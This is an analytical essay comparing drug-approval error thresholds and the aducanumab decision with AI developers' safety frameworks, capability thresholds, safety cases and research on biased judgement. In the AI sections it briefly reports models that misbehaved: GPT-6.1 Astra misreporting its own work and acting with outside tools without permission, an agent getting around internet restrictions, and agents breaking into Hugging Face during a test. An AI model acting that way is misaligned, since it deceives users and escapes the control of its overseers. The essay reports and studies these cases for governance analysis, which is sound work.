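Drug regulators face this trade-off all the time. A trial can, by luck, make a useless drug look effective (a Type I error) or an effective drug look useless (a Type II error). Trials conventionally limit the chance of a Type I error to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would do patients the least harm. It was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual figure, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

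Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in detail in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the paper. They note that drug trials adopted their conventional error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than withholding an effective drug from dying patients.

They first estimate how severe each disease is, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death:

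severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

The deaths and years of disability are age-adjusted US figures for 2010, and the years are weighted by the severity of the disability. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gives 0.07, which is taken as the harm a useless drug does to each patient. The harm from approving a useless drug is therefore 0.07 times the number of patients, and the harm from rejecting an effective one is the severity of the disease times the same number.

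The trial itself also does harm, because participants suffer side effects for nothing if the drug is useless, and each additional participant delays the drug for everyone else if it works. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a new drug is as likely to work as not, and choose the number of participants and the pass mark that minimise the total expected harm.

How severity affects the pass mark is easiest to see in a trial of fixed size. Suppose useless drugs score 0 on average and effective ones score *d*, with chance variation of the usual bell-shaped kind and a standard deviation of 1. The pass mark that minimises harm is then

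*d*/2 − ln(*c*)/*d*,

where *c* is the severity of the disease divided by the harm of a useless drug. If the two errors are equally bad, *c* is 1 and the pass mark lies halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, *c* is about 10 and *d* about 2.8, so the pass mark falls from 1.4 to about 0.6.

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on Type I error | Participants in each half of the trial |
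|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The looser limit would expose patients to more ineffective drugs. If half of all new pancreatic cancer drugs work, about 22% of those that pass would be ineffective. But the trials would reject only about 1% of the effective drugs, whereas conventional trials often reject 10% or 20%. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculate what kind of disease would make a conventional trial that rejects 10% of effective drugs the best choice. It would have only about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, far milder than any disease in the table.

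The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one new drug in five worked, the best limit for pancreatic cancer would fall from about 28% to about 14% in a trial of the same size. The model also treats the side effects of all useless drugs as equally bad and leaves out what patients pay for those drugs. But people who disagree with the assumptions can change the inputs and recalculate the limit. Only patients' health counts in the calculation, so a company could not get a looser limit by pointing to its investment. The company might not even want one because, as Montazerhodjat and Lo observe, it may worry more about side effects than patients dying of pancreatic cancer do, since its shareholders would pay for the lawsuits.

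The FDA still uses the conventional approach. In January 2026 it issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier information. The first method the FDA proposes for designing these trials is to calibrate them to the Type I error rate, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA can also show flexibility by granting accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. The company does not have to show before approval that its drug benefits patients. It is enough to show an effect on a marker, such as a laboratory measurement, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) points out that neither the FDA nor federal law defines that phrase.

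Aducanumab (Aduhelm) is an Alzheimer's drug made by the US company Biogen. More than six million Americans have the disease, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. The FDA's outside advisers voted against the drug in November 2020, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval*, but the FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2021.

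Biogen had first applied for ordinary approval. According to AJMC (2025), a journal of managed care, the inspector general of the US health department later found that the FDA had departed from good practice by examining data outside the original analysis plan and switching to accelerated approval. The House committees criticised an unusually close collaboration between the FDA and Biogen. The FDA had recorded 13 meetings with the company, while congressional investigators found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*.

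Biogen initially priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* reports that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, and other insurers refused to cover the drug, and that Biogen's chief executive resigned. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* calls Aduhelm a failed treatment.

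None of this proves that the FDA gave in to Biogen. Even a reasonable gamble can fail, and people with Alzheimer's had good reason to want the FDA to take risks on their behalf. The inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the review found neither malfeasance nor systemic problems.

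Still, the approval differs from an open weighing of patients' interests. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the severity of Alzheimer's would justify raising the limit on Type I errors from 2.5% to about 5%. The FDA could have announced such a limit before the trials and applied it to every company, and the results would then have decided whether aducanumab passed. Instead, after seeing the data, it changed the requirement from a benefit to patients to an effect on a marker. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the FDA would have treated another company with the same data the same way, because "reasonably likely" has no definition and the records were incomplete.

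Patients' wishes can properly influence such a limit. The FDA has held public meetings on how patients see the risks and benefits of treatment, and Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest using its reports to estimate how bad each error is. Patients who plead for a particular drug after a disappointing trial still give information about how much they would risk for a treatment that works, but not about whether that drug works.

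It is harder to say whether the developer's finances may count. AJMC reports that in two of the three cases FDA leaders raised the possibility that a company might lose its funding and stop research on a disease without good treatments. Hicks could accept this as a concern for future patients, since the company's revenue would support research that might help them. But if a company's finances influence the approval of a particular drug, a company close to bankruptcy faces a looser standard than a rich one with the same evidence, and every company has a reason to claim that it is short of money. A regulator that wants to keep such research going could pay for it directly, without telling patients that a drug is likely to help them.

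The inspector general recommended that the FDA keep better records of its dealings with companies and set criteria for sending more accelerated applications to an internal council for review. The FDA accepted the first recommendation and rejected the second.

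## How AI developers set the standard for their own models

AI developers mostly judge their own models, whereas a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it may sell a medicine. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for, the safeguards they require and who decides. California requires large developers to have one. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, not for missing a standard that all companies share. A developer therefore chooses the risk threshold and the evidence standard, and applies both to a product it wants to sell.

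### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and defines two levels of capability for each. A model at the High level could make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

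These levels describe what a model can do, not how much risk its release would bring. OpenAI states the risk threshold only in the words "sufficiently minimize", without giving a number.

Before OpenAI releases a model, its staff run automated tests with pass marks they have set in advance. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which also weighs other evidence and makes what the company calls a holistic judgement. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and may decide without them. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

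Changes to the framework go through the same process, so one executive can approve a new threshold, decide that a model meets it and release the model. The executive both decides whether to take the risk and benefits from taking it, which is the combination Hansson tells us to look for. The board is a check on this executive only if it learns about a doubtful decision in time.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 version better organised than the previous one, but also objects that its sections on safeguards do not mention a level of assurance. Because OpenAI has not said how sure its advisers need to be, two of them could agree that there is a 90% chance that the safeguards are good enough, and one could recommend release while the other asked for more tests, without either breaking the rules.

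### Different thresholds for the same danger

Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw the line in different places. Anterola and colleagues compared the three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks.

| Company and date of framework | When a model crosses the cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
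| OpenAI, April 2025, High | It can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would follow from a model's abilities, while OpenAI's depends on the abilities alone. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold but stay below Google DeepMind's, for instance because few attackers could get access to it. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a possibly serious risk but postponed choosing a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyberattack abilities, but no test result would commit it to stronger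 safeguards.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies and found it generally unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk.

### Shifting the burden of proof

OpenAI has sometimes made its rules stricter without changing a threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, explains that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

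In February 2026, OpenAI treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber as a precaution. Two months earlier, Coulton had reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI* (2025), that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. The evidence was incomplete. In one public test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.3-Codex got through about 11 steps on average and never reached the end in ten attempts, according to Anterola and colleagues.

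Suppose tests suggest that a model has a 30% chance of being Critical. If OpenAI applied the stricter controls only when it was 95% sure that a model was Critical, they would not apply to this one. They would apply if OpenAI instead had to be 95% sure that a model was *not* Critical before exempting it. The test results and their interpretation are the same under both rules, but the second puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to avoid the controls.

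The stakes can justify the second rule. If missing a Critical model is 19 times as bad as imposing needless controls, controls are worth imposing once the probability that the model is Critical exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Douglas could accept this, because the possible damage from cyberattacks affects only how OpenAI handles its uncertainty and does not require the company to claim that the model is dangerous.

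OpenAI kept to this distinction with Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that new evidence from further tests showed that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first to do so. The August decision had rested on the burden of proof, because OpenAI did not yet have this evidence.

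OpenAI had no ready-made standard for safeguarding a Critical cyber model. Under its 2025 framework, it should halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on August 19 that OpenAI was still preparing a new version. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, but it had paused only the work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Someone could defend this by saying that the new controls were the missing standard, or that OpenAI had not yet found Astra to be Critical. Either way, OpenAI was deciding how much protection a Critical model needs while it had one to release. Koessler and colleagues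 recommend setting thresholds in advance to avoid this situation.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A company that accepts that much overhead probably takes the danger seriously. But customers also learn from a Critical rating that a model is powerful, and the company can still release it. On November 5, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it also rates as Critical, which finds security flaws and works out how to exploit them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its programme for advanced security work.

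A cautious rating protects the public only if the company is equally careful to check that the safeguards the rating triggers work. OpenAI, for example, could require near-certainty before declaring a model harmless but accept weak evidence that its customer vetting works.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

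Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI tightened its threshold or its evidence standard. The model did badly on tests, and the company accepted the results. OpenAI could have argued that the tests were too artificial, or that users would like a model that asks fewer questions.

The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would put safety before revenue. Chief executive Sam Altman described it on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want a model that misreports its own work, so OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public's in this case. The company also hoped to train later models from the same base. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that endangers only people who never use it.

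### Lowering the bar when competitors do

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Fortune (2025) described the rule more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

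The reasoning behind the rule is sound but limited. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would prevent 1,000 attacks a year if nobody else offered a comparable model. If a rival released one without safeguards, the people behind 900 of those attacks might switch to it. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent only 100 attacks, while burdening its honest users just as much. Anterola and colleagues quote related statements from the other two companies. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its framework protects society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection.

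But each company can find its own contribution too small to matter. If ten developers in turn each raise the total risk by 5% and call that increase not meaningful, the total ends up 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. A company could still keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival by being slightly better than the most careless developer. OpenAI would also be judging the rival's safeguards with limited information, and it would save money if it found them weak.

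The rule does better on disclosure, because outsiders would learn that the standard had changed. However, other companies' releases also matter in ordinary reviews. OpenAI lists the baseline risk from other companies' models among the factors its advisory group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened a more basic commitment when it dropped from its policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

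If safety is a collective action problem, there is a case for a company pledging to pause only when it is comfortably ahead. A company that stops while others carry on may lose its influence and prevent little harm. But such a pledge gives the least protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Even if test results are as alarming as before and the company interprets them correctly, its response now depends on how far along its rivals are.

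In September of that year, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, without waiting for other companies to pause too. thezvi observed that OpenAI's troubles left Anthropic in a strong position, and suggested that Anthropic hold back its own next large models in response. Companies would then match each other's caution instead of their risk-taking, though he noted legal concerns about asking for a formal commitment.

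### How twelve frameworks scored

These examples come from the companies that publish most about their decisions. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI wanted to know what the whole industry had promised. In December 2025 they assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on each criterion and gave quotations and reasons, so readers can check all 780 judgements.

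Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54%, the assessment's "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
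| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is the more informative figure. A company can fairly say that nobody yet knows how to estimate some of these risks, and the low ceiling for analysis supports that excuse. The excuse doesn't apply to governance, where at least one competitor already does most of what the assessors ask for. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

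Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The assessors point out that a company that states no limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders then have no stated limit to criticise and may not notice if it changes.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its documents are. The assessors checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, so a lax threshold could outscore a strict one if it was stated more precisely. They also took their criteria from a framework whose lead author was one of the assessors. Anthropic's score of 34% predates its February 2026 policy.

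### Putting thresholds into dollars

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to compare thresholds that now differ in kind. They convert each one into expected harm, the average harm per year that a model would add. For every route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts (*N*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from a success (*h*). They subtract what would have happened without AI and add up the routes:

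added harm = Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀),

where 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public service, lower if the company restricts access and possibly higher if people can download it.

An invented example shows how small improvements compound. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5^5). With 10,000 attempts a year and $1 million of damage from each success, the harm comes to about $313 million a year. A new model raises the chance of success at every stage to 70% and the number of attempts to 12,000. Attacks now succeed about 17% of the time and cause about $2.02 billion of harm, so the model adds about $1.7 billion. If admitting only vetted customers cut exposure to a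 tenth, the model would add about $170 million.

The proposal takes its benchmark from laws in California and New York, which define a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On that estimate, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow to keep the added harm below $1 billion. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year.

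Anterola and colleagues chose the success rates, attack volumes and exposure factors themselves and describe them as illustrative, so the resulting number should not be quoted as a forecast. If the true cost of cybercrime were $100 billion, the added harm would fall to about $13 billion and the permitted exposure would rise to 7.5%. Public access would still be far above the benchmark, so they are more confident in that conclusion than in any claim about restricted access. They also acknowledge that the comparison mixes units, because the laws refer to a single incident and the formula to a yearly total. Ten thousand attacks that each cost $1 million add up to $10 billion, but none would count as catastrophic in California.

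The formula is more useful for showing what a company has to prove. When access is restricted, the result depends entirely on the exposure factor, so an auditor would want to know how often the company's identity checks let the wrong people in and how often users get past its monitoring. A developer's statement that it restricted access doesn't provide either rate.

The proposal also has a simpler trigger that does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the whole 32-step network attack at least some of the time, under fixed conditions and over a preset number of trials. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never completed it.

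This trigger reverses the burden of proof in OpenAI's precautionary rule. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and under the proposed statistical method, one success is enough. But a model that succeeds in one attempt in five on average has about an 11% chance of failing all ten (0.8^10), and it would then count as below the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex had no successes in ten attempts, so it would not have met the trigger, but OpenAI treated it as High. A shared minimum may have to work this way, because companies will find it easier to agree on what a model has done than on which capabilities nobody can rule out.

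The method doesn't yet extend to every danger. For biological weapons, the evidence was too limited to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, the proposal replaces expected harm with a test of whether progress has sped up beyond its previous trend. The method also counts only harms, so it cannot show whether a release is worthwhile. Anterola and colleagues accept this and present their thresholds as a prompt for closer scrutiny rather than a rule for release.

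### Safety cases before training continues

A model can do damage before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The decision to continue training a model can therefore also put outsiders at risk.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, stated that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

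According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines would let senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each veto a training run. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group can only advise on a release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but neither internal nor external deployment, so on paper the head of safety's veto would not extend to releasing a model.

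OpenAI has since narrowed this gap. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its public release. It concedes that these requirements slow OpenAI's releases. But it says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review OpenAI's decisions, and it does not extend the individual vetoes to release.

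thezvi welcomed the September guidelines as far better than current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident even if safeguards stopped it. Sean Heelan, whom he quotes, made a more basic objection. In Heelan's view, OpenAI starts from the position that its training must go ahead and that it will try to keep incidents to a minimum. It should instead guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, and train only if it can keep that guarantee. If the guarantee is hard to give, that is the company's problem.

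Heelan puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, arguing that it should stop if it cannot tell whether its containment will hold. A company that promised only to minimise incidents could carry on despite that uncertainty. thezvi is more lenient and could accept some expected damage, provided it stayed well within what OpenAI could pay for and OpenAI did pay.

### Who should define severe harm

All of these rules depend on what counts as severe. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to harm "at severe scale" without giving a figure, and the company has said that society should define severe harm. This is a respectable position, because the people who would bear the harm never agreed to let a company decide how much of it matters. MacGillivray and others make the same complaint about scientists. But a developer with a finished model cannot wait for society to agree on a definition. If it releases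 the model without one, it has still decided which harms to accept, and nobody else can tell which they are.

OpenAI gives different figures for severe harm in different documents. In its Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get the most attention. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which follows the law, the definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be severe under the second definition but not the first.

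The definition a company chooses also determines which dangers it looks for. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking the risk that its models could manipulate people, partly because such harm did not fit its definition of severe. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this argument entirely unpersuasive. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denied that this excuses OpenAI. OpenAI has since covered harmful manipulation again, in the framework it wrote to meet its legal obligations. There, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

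Legislators have thus begun to supply the definition that Google DeepMind asked for. However, the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define how severe an outcome must be, without limiting how likely it may be. A one-in-ten yearly chance of such an incident and a one-in-a-million chance both count as risks of catastrophe. Nuclear regulators also limit probability.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as hoping that international standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI later proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate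 safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose out commercially.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Such a body could stop companies from undercutting each other's standards, although its founders would all gain from a lenient threshold. They may be able to agree on how to test a model, but they have no more right than a single company to decide how many deaths the public should risk.

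Until a legislature sets a maximum acceptable probability of harm, each developer has to choose its own. It could publish this limit before testing begins, for example a yearly chance of no more than one in 100,000 that its model contributes to an incident with more than 50 deaths. Any estimate of whether the model meets the limit would be rough. But regulators and the public could object to a published number, which they cannot do while it remains implicit in the word "severe".

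## How far interests distort judgement and independence corrects it

A published limit restrains a developer only if somebody estimates the risk honestly, and the developer's own staff now make most of those estimates. Most of these staff probably mean to be honest. Psychologists and economists have measured how far people's judgements shift towards the answer that suits them or their employer, but they studied students, accountants, drug researchers and factory inspectors. Each result has to be adapted before it can be applied to safety engineers at AI companies.

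### How long people keep looking

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited. Some had been told that the strip would change colour if they were healthy, and others that it would change if they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Those hoping for a change waited longer before they accepted the result.

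In another of their experiments, people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News, those who liked him kept turning cards, looking for something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

People in these experiments could favour one answer by stopping their search at different times, even if they read every strip or card correctly. Suppose the dosing system makes a dangerous error on 5% of prescriptions, and its engineers test it on batches of 20. It has about a 36% chance of passing one batch with no dangerous errors. If the engineers suspect the test software whenever the system fails, and allow the system up to two more batches, its chance of passing rises to about 74%, even though every batch is a fair test and the engineers never alter a result.

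Stricter scrutiny of bad news can also be sensible. If one person in 100 has the deficiency and a real strip is wrong 5% of the time, about 84% of people who test positive are healthy, while almost all negative results are correct. A person with a bad result therefore has more reason to check it. Similarly, an engineer who has seen 10,000 clean trials may reasonably wonder whether the next failure is a fault in the test. The saliva experiment cannot fully separate this kind of caution from wishful thinking, because the unwelcome result was also the surprising one.

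*The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. This leaves little room for bias when an engineer counts errors under a fixed definition, but a great deal when OpenAI's advisers judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

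### Whom the auditor works for

Accountants have clearer professional duties than most safety engineers. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether those duties protect them from bias. The researchers gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers, five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

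Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. When the auditors gave their own figures for the disputed items, those working for the company again leaned in its favour, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment probably understates the effect in practice. The auditors had no real client, earned nothing by pleasing one and did not have to defend their opinions. They had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction. On the other hand, Moore and colleagues chose cases at the edge of the rules, and auditors would have had less room to differ over routine accounts.

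Two further experiments investigated the cause. In each, 112 members of the public played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. Each agent first gave a public opinion and then a private estimate that only the experimenters would see. The agents earned extra money if their private estimates came close to that of eight professors of accounting and finance, who valued the company at $14 million.

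| | Agents for the buyer | Agents for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimate, second experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Private estimate, third experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

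In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' incentives, offering some a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains and some the chance of future business. The private estimates did not differ significantly between these groups. Even agents on a fixed fee, who had nothing to gain from a biased estimate, favoured their side.

If this carries over to AI companies, a developer cannot make its safety staff impartial just by keeping their pay separate from the launch, because they would still know which side they were on. But the experiments don't show that money is harmless. The experiments had only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also only a few dollars, while a safety engineer may own company shares worth more than her house.

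She also differs from the agents in ways that could help. They had met their clients only minutes earlier, had no expertise in valuing companies and had just argued for one side. Her job is to find faults, and colleagues may respect her for finding them. We cannot infer from the figures in these experiments how far off her estimate of a model's risk would be.

### Who pays for the trial

Individual bias matters less if an institution's procedures catch it. Drug trials have stricter procedures than most AI evaluations, including random assignment of patients and written protocols. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the medical research network Cochrane, examined whether trials funded by manufacturers still favour their products.

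Interests do distort judgement. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers that compared studies with different sponsors, and industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If half of all independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64% of industry-sponsored ones would. The reviewers could not say how much larger the reported benefits were, because the 19 papers that had looked at this had data too different to combine, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

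Part of the gap may come from which treatments each funder chooses to test. A company that pays for a large trial will pick a drug it expects to work, whereas a public funder may prefer a treatment that doctors disagree about. That difference would give industry more favourable results even if every trial were perfectly run.

This does not as easily explain why the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. Agreement was 0.83 times as common as in other studies, although that figure rests on only six papers. The researchers had presumably run the trial, reported the numbers, and then described them more favourably than was justified.

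Lundh and colleagues also found that the usual checklists for bias did not account for the difference. These checklists ask, for instance, whether the researchers assigned patients at random and hid from them which treatment they were getting. A sponsor can meet these standards and still choose a weak rival drug or a measure of success that favours its own. An AI developer can likewise choose which tests to run and how hard to try to make its model misbehave. An outsider who checks only whether the company ran those tests properly would miss the effect of these choices. The ratio of 1.27 can't be applied to AI, because few AI evaluations have an independent counterpart to compare them with.

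### The Challenger launch

Rules and professional duties also failed in the unusually well-documented decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. The engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rings and let hot gas escape, so they recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the rings on the coldest flight so far.

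NASA's managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk in private, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position and recommended the launch to accommodate a major customer. NASA was under pressure too, because it had promised far more flights a year than it was managing. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the commission that a contractor normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that on the night before the launch the engineers had to prove that it was not.

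On this account, schedule pressure reversed the burden of proof for launching Challenger. Normally, the launch would have been delayed because nobody could prove that the O-rings would hold. Instead, the engineers had to prove that the rings would fail, and they could not, so the launch went ahead without anyone having to misread the data.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagrees in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She traces the mistake to 1981, when hot gas first damaged a ring in flight. The design did not allow for this. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol studied the damage and decided that the remaining safety margin was sufficient, so flights continued. As the engineers saw more damage, they came to expect it, and each safe return seemed to confirm that it was acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She found no sign that the managers had knowingly broken the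 rules or gambled with the crew's lives.

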